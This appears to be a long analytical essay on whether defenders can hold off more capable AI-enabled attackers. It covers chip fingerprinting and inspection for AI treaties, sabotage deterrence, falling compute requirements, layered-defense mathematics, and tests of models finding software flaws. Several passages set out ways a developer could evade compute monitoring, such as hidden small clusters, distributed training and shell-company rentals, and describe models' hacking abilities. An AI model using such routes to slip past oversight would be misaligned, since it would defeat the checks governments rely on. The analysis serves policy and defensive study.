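1. At random moments, each chip's built-in software copies the model weights in its memory. Weights are the numbers that a model learns during training. The chip then saves a hash of them, a short fingerprint that in practice only those exact numbers would produce. If the moments were predictable, a developer could swap in harmless weights beforehand.
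2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including the data and settings. Inspectors check that this transcript would really have produced the fingerprinted weights, and then check whether the run broke any rules.
3. Governments track chips from the factory onward. Inspectors pick some at random and examine them for fingerprints that the developer failed to report and for signs of tampering.

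Inspectors do not have to examine every chip, because one fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. Suppose a developer owns C chips and uses k of them in a forbidden run for 30 days. If each chip saves a fingerprint about every ten days, 95% of the chips in the run will have saved at least one. The chance that inspectors examine n chips and find nothing is then

(1 − 0.95k / C)^n.

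Researchers measure AI training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy about 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days. If the developer owned 100,000 such chips, inspectors who examined 63 a month would have a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit estimated that if the world had ten million faster chips, catching a run of this size anywhere would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021.

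Inspectors need some skill in hardware security for this work, but they don't need to be better AI researchers than the developer. Shavit assumes that a government's hackers with unlimited access to a chip could defeat its protections, but would almost certainly damage it in ways an inspector could see. An attacker who found a way to leave no visible damage would defeat the system.

Chips that train AI can also run climate models and other software, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell these jobs apart from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security features. The system does nothing about a dangerous model once somebody has trained it and copied it elsewhere.

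Later proposals rely less on the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds taps on network cables, power sensors, partial reruns of declared jobs and whistleblower programs. If one method fails, another may still catch the violation. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools treaties need most are still at the research stage, including chips that count their own operations, proofs of what a chip was used to train, and remote off-switches. Koopmanschap and Barten are less worried, because inspectors who know where the chips are can always cut the power.

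They think it would be much harder to find chips that a country had hidden before joining an agreement. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Researchers at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller known companies, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner.

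### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, want to use chip monitoring to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². This limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models. If a country broke the rules, the others would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to disrupting its project.

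Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored building. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could break the rules, but only slowly.

Someone can support this treaty and still agree with Yudkowsky that weak pivotal acts don't exist, because inspectors and governments would carry it out without a new AI. But Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, which suggests that people who want to stop rival projects lack political will more than skill.

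MIRI's researchers still accept something close to the claim that a defender must out-think every attacker once superintelligence exists. Scher and colleagues reject the alternative of building better defenses because they expect superintelligence to make possible at least one catastrophic technology that is too hard to defend against. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that a model that takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run, and that nobody knows how to prove that every copy of a model is gone. On this view, ordinary inspectors can protect against superintelligence only by preventing anyone from building it.

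### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that major powers would honor a voluntary halt, because each would suspect the others of cheating. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, since they would be in danger whether that state kept control of the AI or lost it. The threat of sabotage should deter any state from trying.

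The sabotage could begin with spying and hackers quietly spoiling a training run. Rivals could then move on to open cyberattacks on a data center's power or cooling, and finally to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect its project for long. A data center deep underground would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

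Under MAIM, the state defending itself has the advantage that attackers usually have. A training run depends on chips, electricity, cooling, software and loyal staff all working for months, and a rival only has to disrupt one of them. A country that is behind in AI might therefore be able to stop the leader. But the leader's AI could become good enough at protecting computer networks to keep the weaker country's hackers out. The weaker country would then have to consider missiles, which would be far more dangerous.

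MAIM requires each state to see what its rivals are doing. Satellites can find a giant data center but cannot show whether it is training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A breakthrough in software might leave no outward sign. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spies can often supply the missing information, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. They also suggest that an AI could inspect a site and report only whether the work there was acceptable, without revealing secrets.

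This answer is reasonable while the leading projects are enormous. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known data center at the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, about 150 times the minimum size that satellites can reliably detect. The answer is less convincing near the end of a project. Developers save many copies of a model during training, so if a state destroyed the data center too late, its rival might be able to resume work somewhere else.

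Another objection is that sabotage could start a war. A government might mistake an ordinary software failure for an attack, or bomb a data center that was harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what counts as each level of escalation, to develop cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles, and to build large data centers far from cities. They note that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide many cyberattacks. That makes retaliation less likely, but it also weakens deterrence, because a state that blames its failed training run on bad luck won't learn that its rivals will stop it.

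Leaders might also be too frightened of escalation to carry out the threat. Barnett, defending an international agreement, answers that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI projects would probably be worried enough to act against others. This argument fits a treaty better than MAIM, in which a state may hold back only because it fears sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope states will use the time to agree on ways to verify one another's projects.

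### When fewer chips are enough

A large nuclear explosion releases a lot of energy no matter how intelligent its designers are. But AI researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, using better algorithms and data, so a more intelligent developer can gradually escape a monitor that only watches chips.

Estimates of the speed vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), researcher Anson Ho's personal best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) forecasts about a twentyfold improvement over the following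 year, with a range of 2 to 200.

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. At full speed, about 11,600 H100s could do this in 100 days, and they would fill a data center just large enough for satellites to find reliably. Ho's range leads to very different situations two years later:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after two years | H100s for a 100-day run | Time until 16 H100s are enough |
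|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 9.5 years |
| 10× | 10²⁴ | 116 | 2.9 years |
| 50× | 4 × 10²² | 5 | 1.7 years |

On Ho's best guess, within two years the run would fit into an ordinary building, and within three into a cluster that MIRI's treaty leaves unmonitored. Real chips do not run at full speed, so a developer would need perhaps two or three times as many, but with a tenfold improvement each year this would add only a few months. Random inspections would also become much more expensive, because catching runs a hundred times smaller would take about 23,000 inspectors instead of Shavit's 232, even if the world made no more chips.

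Small projects may benefit less than these averages imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get larger. Ho takes this seriously but points out that the result is extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the largest runs it describes. Ho also thinks much of the progress comes from better data, which can include the output of stronger models. A secret project could cheaply train a small model on the output of a large one that was already available.

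Shavit suggests that the most worrying models may be those at the frontier, which will still need many chips. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has been growing fivefold a year, so inspectors could still expect to see the first company to reach a new capability, which would give governments some warning. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after larger models appear, and the number of people able to train one would keep rising.

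To slow this down, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This means watching people as well as chips, though far fewer people than the Panopticon would. Barnett warns that restrictions on human researchers would be much less effective once AI could do the research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore considers scanning all requests to AI models for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already scan for other prohibited uses, so adding one more would be fairly easy, but it would be hard to prove to foreign inspectors that the scanning covered everything.

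A developer might also split a training run among many small clusters connected over the internet. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but expects a skilled adversary might evade the traffic monitoring.

### Renting chips abroad

A company can train a model on rented chips. US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule meant to close this gap. The rule took effect on November 19.

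The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places. It applies to data centers anywhere in the world, and to chips whose owner changes their use after export.

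The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure of chip speed. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. That is far below the 11,600 in the example above, but if the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the same run would drop below the limit in about 14 months.

A customer could also try renting smaller amounts from several data centers. The rule counts "linked" data centers together, including those digitally connected to work as a unit, so connecting them for one training run might put them over the limit. A supplier would still have to know about the connection and who was really renting the chips. Cameras and seismic stations are little help in finding out who is behind a shell company, so this part of the defense depends on financial records and honest reporting.

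The rule is also much narrower than a treaty against dangerous AI. It controls which companies can use American chips, not what they train, and a company based in a permitted country could rent a million chips without breaking it. But renting could make such a treaty easier to enforce. Barnett recommends that governments steer small customers toward renting instead of buying, because rented chips stay in a few large data centers where inspectors can find them and operators can turn them off.

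## Many attackers against many layers of defense

Inspectors who combine chip fingerprints, power sensors and whistleblowers do not need any one of these methods to be reliable, as long as a cheat has to get past all of them. Computer security relies heavily on the same idea, called defense in depth. For example, a thief who wants a company's files may have to steal a password, slip past a firewall, install software that the antivirus program does not recognize, and copy the files without setting off an alarm.

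But the attacker can try again after a failure, and with AI, each attempt may soon take very little effort. AI attackers could be more numerous, faster or more skillful than human ones, and these advantages have very different effects on a layered defense.

### More attackers

Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, calculates how many layers it takes to hold off a given number of attacks. Suppose a target has n layers, and each fails against a given attack with probability p. If the layers fail independently, the attack gets through all of them with probability pⁿ, and fails with probability 1 − pⁿ. If N attacks are also independent of one another, they all fail with probability (1 − pⁿ)^N. The likelihood L that at least one succeeds is therefore

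L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N.

When the risk L is small, it is roughly N × pⁿ. Doubling the number of attacks doubles the risk, but each new layer multiplies the risk by p. If each layer fails 43% of the time, one extra layer makes up for 2.3 times as many attacks. Ten of these weak layers keep the risk from five attacks at about one in a thousand. Keeping it there takes 25 layers against a million attacks and 41 against a trillion.

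Skill has a much larger effect, because a more skillful attacker raises p at every layer. With ten layers, doubling the number of attacks from five to ten raises the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%, and adding an eleventh layer cancels the increase. If five attackers are instead twice as likely to get past each layer (p = 86%), the risk rises to 71%, and the defender would need 57 layers to bring it back to 0.1%.

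Organizations face these two problems in different proportions. Lohn's *Defense in Depth* (2019) contrasts companies that hold valuable data, which may face a great many fairly unskilled attacks, with armed forces, which may face only a few attacks, but by experts. Someone guarding against the end of civilization has reason to worry about both, since cheap AI could supply the numbers and advanced AI the skill.

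### Faster attackers

A layer can also be useful even if it always fails eventually, because it gives the defender time to notice the intruder. In Lohn's model of this strategy, the defender detects intruders at rate λ, and the attacker spends time τ on each layer. The attacker's chance of getting through n layers unnoticed is e^(−λτn).

If AI makes both sides a million times faster, λτ stays the same, but the attacker can make a million times as many attempts in a year. When λτ is 1, the defender needs 14 more layers to compensate. A speedup that only the attacker gets is more serious. With 20 layers and λτ starting at 1, an attacker who becomes twice as fast is about 22,000 times as likely to get through unnoticed. The defender must double the number of layers to restore the original odds.

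Defenders have some control over these speeds. They can lock an account after several wrong passwords, limit how quickly files leave the network, or require a person to approve a risky action. Attackers often move slowly to avoid setting off alarms, so they may not be able to use all the speed that AI gives them.

Numbers matter much more if the defender relies on repairing layers as fast as attackers break them. Lohn calculates that the number of layers must then exceed

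N × (time to find and repair a broken layer) / (time to find and break one).

If an attacker breaks one layer a day and a repair takes ten days, 11 layers can hold off one attacker. Holding off a hundred attackers would require more than 1,000 layers. Lohn concludes that this "whack-a-mole" is untenable for an organization with many enemies, unless it can slow them down a lot and repair its defenses quickly.

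### Attackers that learn

In the model so far, an attacker who fails has to start again from the first layer. In practice, an intruder who has learned a password still knows it on the next attempt. Lohn therefore also models attackers who keep their progress. A layer they have broken stays open to them until the defender notices them, removes them and repairs everything.

An attacker who succeeds on each try with probability p will fail (1 − p)/p times on average before breaking a layer. If the defender notices each failed try with probability d, Lohn puts the risk from N attackers at

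L = 1 − (1 − (1 − d)^(n(1 − p)/p))^N.

In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer takes 20 tries to break on average, so p is 5%, and the defender notices 5% of failed tries. The average attacker would fail 285 times before breaking all 15 layers, and the chance that the defender notices none of these failures is about one in 2.2 million. At those odds, the risk that at least one of the 100,000 attackers gets through is 4.4%.

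This figure is too optimistic, because the formula treats every attacker as having average luck. Some attackers will break a layer on their first or second try and give the defender little chance to notice. Adding up the chances of breaking a layer on the first try, on the second after one unnoticed failure, and so on gives

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)),

which is 51% in this example. The chance of breaking all 15 layers unnoticed is then about one in 22,000. Four or five of the 100,000 attackers would probably succeed, so the risk of at least one breach is about 99%. But 22 layers would bring it back below 5%, so Lohn is still right that a modest number of extra layers can make up for an enormous number of attackers.

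If the attackers are smarter, they might break a layer on half their tries, and the defender might notice only 1% of their failures. Each attacker would then have a 99% chance of passing any one layer unnoticed, and an 86% chance of passing all 15. At least one of three such attackers would almost certainly succeed. The table gives the number of layers needed to keep the risk of a breach below 5%.

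| Attackers | Layers needed against one | Layers needed against 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Break a layer on 5% of tries; defender notices 5% of failures | 5 | 22 |
| Break a layer on 50% of tries; defender notices 1% of failures | about 300 | about 1,460 |

A defender facing 100,000 times as many attackers needs fewer than five times as many layers, but smarter attackers would require at least 60 times as many, which no real organization could build. Someone who believes the superiority claim can fairly say that layers protect against many attackers but not against highly intelligent ones.

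However, p and d also depend on the defense. A brilliant hacker is no better than a poor one at getting into a computer that has no network connection. If the defender could find a signal that even the smarter attackers gave off in half of their failed attempts, 36 layers would hold back all 100,000 of them, although each layer would still fail half the time. A better alarm could therefore replace more than 1,400 layers, provided it detected something the attackers could not learn to hide.

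### Layers that fail together

The calculations above assume that layers fail independently, which is often false. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much depends on this assumption. If ten safety measures each fail 10% of the time, and they fail independently, a disaster gets through once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, a disaster gets through once in ten cases, and the last nine measures add nothing. Dung and Mai compared seven methods of making AI safe and tentatively concluded that many of them share the same weaknesses.

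Most real defenses lie between these extremes. Lohn represents this with a dependence factor f, which multiplies the chance that each further layer fails once the earlier ones have failed:

L = 1 − (1 − f^(n − 1)pⁿ)^N.

If ten layers each fail 10% of the time, let f be how many times more likely a layer is to fail once the layers before it have failed. The layers are independent when f is 1, and they all fail together when f is 10. When f is 5, each layer after the first has a 50% chance of failing if the earlier ones have failed, so an attack has about a 2 in 10,000 chance of getting through all ten. That may be good enough for an office, but it is about two million times the chance with independent layers.

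A very capable attacker can make layers fail together by finding what they have in common. Suppose one attacker in 1,000 can take over the administrator's account and switch off every defense. At least one attacker in 1,000 will then succeed, however many layers the defender adds. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* argues that this is a particular concern when the opponent is a superhuman AI or a powerful state. The essay adds that each new layer makes the system harder to understand and gives the attacker more to exploit.

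An experiment with AI programmers gives some idea of how strong these correlations are. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 study in which 27 people separately wrote the same missile-defense program and tended to make mistakes on the same inputs. This time, AI coding agents built on 23 models and writing in three programming languages produced 48 programs good enough to test on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

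Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues combined the programs in every possible group of three and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for one program to 131 for a group, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the test used random inputs. An attacker would search for the few hundred inputs on which several programs fail and use those every time.

Better AI may not solve this problem. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), the errors of different AI models become more alike as the models become more capable, and a model that judges other models' work favors those that resemble it. A company that uses the best available model for every layer might therefore get layers that are better but less independent. It could instead add a different kind of layer, such as a person who has to turn a key.

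Attackers can also be too similar, which helps the defender. In the simple model with ten layers, each attack has about a 1 in 4,600 chance of success, so at least one of a million independent attacks would almost certainly succeed. But a million copies of one computer worm have little more chance than a single copy, because they all try the same trick. Lohn worries that AI will end this advantage by making each attacker inventive enough to try something different. Whether it does depends on how much the attackers differ. A million copies of one AI model may produce many of the same attacks, just as the coding agents made many of the same mistakes.

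### Closing every gap

A defender can also stop a more skillful attacker by leaving no gaps. As with the half-built border wall, this can become possible when both sides invest more, even if neither gains on the other. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern OD-scaling, because growth in investment favors offense first and defense later. It begins with gap exploitation, in which the attacker strikes where there is little protection, and ends with defensive saturation, in which everything is fully protected.

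In their simple model of an invasion, a border has ten crossing points, each with room for one division, and an attacker must outnumber the defender two to one to break through. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has one division, the attacker can send all of it to one crossing, where it meets a tenth of a division, and 0.8 of a division breaks through. With two divisions on each side, 1.2 break through. With five on each side, the defender has half a division at every crossing, and no attackers break through.

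The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 succeeded partly because of gaps in the German defenses. A long deception campaign made German commanders spread their forces over many possible landing places, while the Allies concentrated on five beaches. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that larger armies on both sides would have helped the Germans, who could then have defended every plausible beach even without seeing through the deception.

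Four conditions are enough to produce OD-scaling:

- Full protection at a point stops nearly every attack there.
- A large enough investment can fully protect every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can get through at least one point.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but does real harm if it succeeds at any of them.

Missile defense probably does not meet the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor hits 80% of the time, 4% of the missiles get through. Four missiles would hit in an attack of 100 and 40 in an attack of 1,000, even though the ship would fire ten times as many interceptors against the larger attack. It cannot form a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and fight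 several opponents in turn.

Software flaws fit the pattern more closely. Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula for them becomes simpler when both sides make the same effort. If a program has 100 flaws and each side independently finds each one with probability q, the attacker can expect

100q(1 − q)

usable flaws. The number is 9 when q is 0.1, reaches a maximum of 25 when q is 0.5, and falls to about 1 when q is 0.99. At that point, even an attacker who found all 100 flaws would have only one that the defender had missed.

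However, one usable flaw may be enough. When q is 0.99, the attacker still has a 63% chance of having at least one. To reduce that chance to 1%, the defender would have to find about 99.99% of the flaws. Unless other layers of defense stand behind the software, saturation therefore has to be very nearly complete to protect against an attack that needs to work only once.

### Flaws that only the attacker can see

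Both sides could see all of those 100 flaws. Suppose there are also ten that only a more intelligent attacker can see, as a believer in the superiority claim would expect. The attacker finds each of these with probability q too, and the defender removes none. The expected number of usable flaws is then 100q(1 − q) + 10q.

| q | From the 100 shared flaws | With 10 more that only the attacker can see |
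|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 11 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 |

More effort now leaves the defender with ten holes, not none.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn's survey of arguments about AI and cyberattacks, describes two ways in which a weaker and a stronger AI might find flaws. In one, both draw at random from the same pool. A strong defender might fix a million flaws while a weak attacker finds only a thousand, but the attacker succeeds if even one of its thousand remains unfixed. If the pool contained two million flaws, about 500 of the attacker's would still work. In the other, the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one does and more, so the weak attacker has no unfixed flaws to use.

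The superiority claim is stronger if discovery is nested than if it is random. Under nested discovery, a defender is safe if it finds everything its opponents could find, but if it falls behind, it is exposed to flaws it cannot see. Under random discovery, the defender has to find every flaw in the pool. Real searches probably combine the two, because many flaws are easy to spot once somebody looks, while a few require a rare insight.

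### Sparse and dense search

Whether defenders can exhaust the pool of flaws depends on how thoroughly they search. Chauvin's *Vulnerabilities and exploits* distinguishes between sparse and dense search. Search was sparse until recently because people had time to examine only a small part of the world's software, so attackers and defenders rarely looked in the same place. Sparse search favors the attacker. If a body of software has 10,000 flaws and each side independently finds 1% of them, the attacker has 100 flaws and the defender has fixed about one of those.

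Fuzzing, in which a program feeds random or unusual inputs to software until something breaks, did little to change this because it takes a lot of work to set up and misses many kinds of flaws. AI can read almost any code with little preparation, so Chauvin expects a move to dense search, in which the defender finds nearly all the flaws. If the defender in the example finds 99% of the 10,000 flaws, only about one of the attacker's 100 will still work.

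Chauvin guesses that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, together with earlier models and tools, has found 70% to 80% of the severe flaws in the code that people used it to review. He argues that severe flaws are often easy to recognize and that most had survived because nobody had looked for them. If that is right, few flaws require a superior mind to find. He makes exceptions for some memory errors, flaws that depend on the exact timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, though he is least sure about the protocols. The security writer Schneier (2026) also expects the number of flaws that AI finds to rise and then fall as fewer remain, but does not know how high or how soon it will peak.

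Garfinkel and Dafoe's model relies on three assumptions, and recent developments affect each differently. The first is that the two sides discover flaws independently. If both use the same AI model on the same code, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favors the defender. For example, if each side independently finds 75 of 100 flaws, the attacker has about 19 that the defender missed, but if both find the same 75, the attacker has none. However, attackers can also deliberately look where defenders have not, and some already avoid code that they know defenders have fuzzed.

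The second assumption is that nobody adds new flaws, which is false for most software. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models a pool of flaws that keeps refilling while repair teams have limited capacity, and concludes that faster discovery alone is not enough. If programmers add 100 flaws a month and the defender takes two weeks to find each one, about 50 will be undiscovered at any time, however long the defender keeps searching. Chauvin proposes searching new code before releasing it, so that these flaws never reach the public. This does not help old devices that nobody updates, and slow repairs can leave other users exposed for weeks.

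The third assumption is that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left. In practice, a searcher increasingly rediscovers the same flaws. If each search lands on a random flaw, finding 99% of them takes nearly seven times as much work as finding half, and finding 99.9% takes ten times as much as finding half. A rich defender could pay for that, especially with cheap AI, but the last flaws may also be much harder to recognize than the first. Garfinkel and Dafoe tested the effects of correlated discoveries and diminishing returns and found that the basic pattern still held. It fails if only the attacker can see some flaws and new ones of that kind keep appearing.

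### The advantages of owning the network

Lohn's survey lists nine arguments that favor cyber defenders and nine that favor attackers, without trying to decide which side has the advantage. Two of the arguments are both true, though they seem to contradict each other. Attackers "must penetrate all defenses" because a campaign has to pass every layer, but they "only need one success" because only one of many campaigns has to do so. These correspond to n and N in the layer formula, respectively.

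Several of the defender's advantages come from owning the network under attack. The owner decides which computers connect to each other, can record almost everything that happens on them, and can disconnect anything too risky to leave online. The owner can also install as much computing power as it can afford, while an intruder has to run a small AI model on the victim's machines or send data to a larger one elsewhere, and either might reveal the attack. For example, a defender can easily scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, but an intruder who copied that much out of the network might set off an alarm.

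An attacker with access to the world's best AI might therefore have to rely on a much weaker one once inside the defender's network. The attacker can still use the best AI for work done outside the network, such as studying open-source software. Owning a network also doesn't guarantee that the defender understands it. Rob Joyce, who led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, said that his staff took the time to know a target's network better than the people who designed and protected it.

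Defenders also greatly outnumber attackers and can warn one another. When one company discovers a new attack, others can soon block it, whereas attackers hesitate to share their best methods because defenders might be listening. *The Adversarial Discount* calculates how much shared warnings help a defender with many systems. If a warning from one system doesn't help the others, the protection on each can shrink toward nothing as their number grows, but if every warning helps everywhere, the attacker gains no advantage from having more targets. The same paper argues that companies will probably share too little, because each pays for its own contribution while everyone benefits, and spend too much on protections that only divert attackers to someone else.

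Attackers' advantages include choosing the time, target and goal of an attack. Defenders must keep their systems running and often need permission to change them, which can delay fixes. AI could shorten some of these delays, for example by checking whether an update is safe to install, but an organization would still have to decide how much authority to give the AI.

These advantages are weaker for a defender of civilization than for the owner of a network. Nobody can disconnect the atmosphere or redesign the human immune system, although a government can still add layers such as clean air in public buildings. A company can also survive a breach and repair the damage. Majumdar and Chavan found in simulations that faster repair can shorten the time an attacker spends inside a system without making a break-in less likely. Faster repair helps against a thief who is slowly copying a database,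 but not against an attacker who needs only a minute to release something that can't be retrieved.

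## Small models against the strongest model at finding software flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic acted on a belief close to the superiority claim when it withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public and gave it to selected defenders first. It did so because the model seemed better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Within two days, the security company AISLE replied that small, cheap models could recognize some of the same flaws. Much of the argument that followed was about marketing, but several teams also tested strong and weak models on the same software, a comparison nobody can run for gray goo or a pivotal act.

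### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to search for flaws in their own software and in open-source code. More than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

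Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, which has a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

Anthropic expected models this capable to spread before long, perhaps to people who would misuse them. If defenders search first and repair the flaws they find, attackers who later get an equally good model will find fewer left. Because repairs last, the plan requires only a temporary lead, provided that defenders make the repairs in time.

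Anthropic also had a product to sell, and a warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also an advertisement for it. After the free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens they fed into the model (a token is roughly a short word) and $125 per million it produced.

Mythos Preview's lead looked short. Within a month, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had succeeded in three of ten, and no model before it had completed the attack. A difference of one attempt is too small to show which model was better.

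Both companies have continued to give defenders early or special access. Anthropic added about 150 organizations to Project Glasswing in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and since October security professionals have been able to apply for three levels of access to its strongest models. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers.

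### Small models and the same two flaws

AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs vulnerabilities, so it benefits if customers believe that the system around a model matters more than the model. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, reports a test on two of the flaws that Anthropic had publicized, one in OpenBSD and one in FreeBSD, a related operating system.

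The researchers cut out the short piece of code containing each flaw and sent it to eight models in a single message. For FreeBSD, they also explained what the code did and which part of its input came from the network. For OpenBSD, they hinted at the kind of arithmetic error to look for. The models could not run the code or use tools, but they didn't have to find the right piece among millions of lines.

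All eight models found the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its weights at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens. Anyone can download it. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only GPT-OSS-120b, a larger model of the same family, worked it out completely, while Qwen3 32B classified the code as secure.

A reader then gave GPT-OSS-20b the repaired FreeBSD code, and the model still reported a vulnerability. In response, AISLE tested seven of the models on both versions, usually three times each. The table also includes AISLE's grades for the models on the OpenBSD flaw.

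| Model | Found the FreeBSD flaw | Recognized the repaired code as safe | OpenBSD grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | B+ |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | not retested | not retested | C+ |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |
| Codestral | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |

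Together, the seven models flagged the flawed FreeBSD code in all 20 runs, but they also flagged the repaired code in 13 of 19 runs. A program that flagged all code as dangerous would have found the flaw just as often. An alarm was only about 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there, so if one piece of code in 1,000 had a flaw, an alarm would raise the chance of a flaw from 0.1% to about 0.15%. The models might do better on ordinary code, since the repaired version looks almost the same as the flawed one.

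Fort accepts that the hints make these results an upper limit on what the models could do alone, and that a tool with so many false positives would overwhelm the software's maintainers. He argues that other parts of a system can catch the false positives. He also found that no model was best at everything. In another test, AISLE showed more than 25 models a short program that looked vulnerable but was safe. GPT-OSS-20b got it right, while GPT-OSS-120b and many large commercial models got it wrong. AISLE first ran this test in May 2025, and Anthropic's later models pass it.

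### Searching a whole operating system for under $100

Fort, in *System Over Model*, answers the objection that AISLE had shown the models where to look. The company built a deliberately simple scanner that goes through every file in a program:

1. A cheap model reads the file and writes a short briefing on what it does and where outside data enters.
2. The model reads the file again with this briefing and lists possible flaws. Its instructions describe common kinds of memory error.
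3. The model reviews each suspected flaw several times, looking for reasons to reject it, and can search the rest of the program for evidence. A last review decides which ones to keep.

AISLE first tried the scanner on the 1,653-line file that had contained the FreeBSD flaw. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in one of 18, so an alarm was now 13 times as likely when the flaw was there. GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong about the repaired code every time, was now right about it every time, although it missed the real flaw once. The reviews made the model much more useful without making it more intelligent. These figures count only alarms about this one flaw, so they leave out any other false positives in the file.

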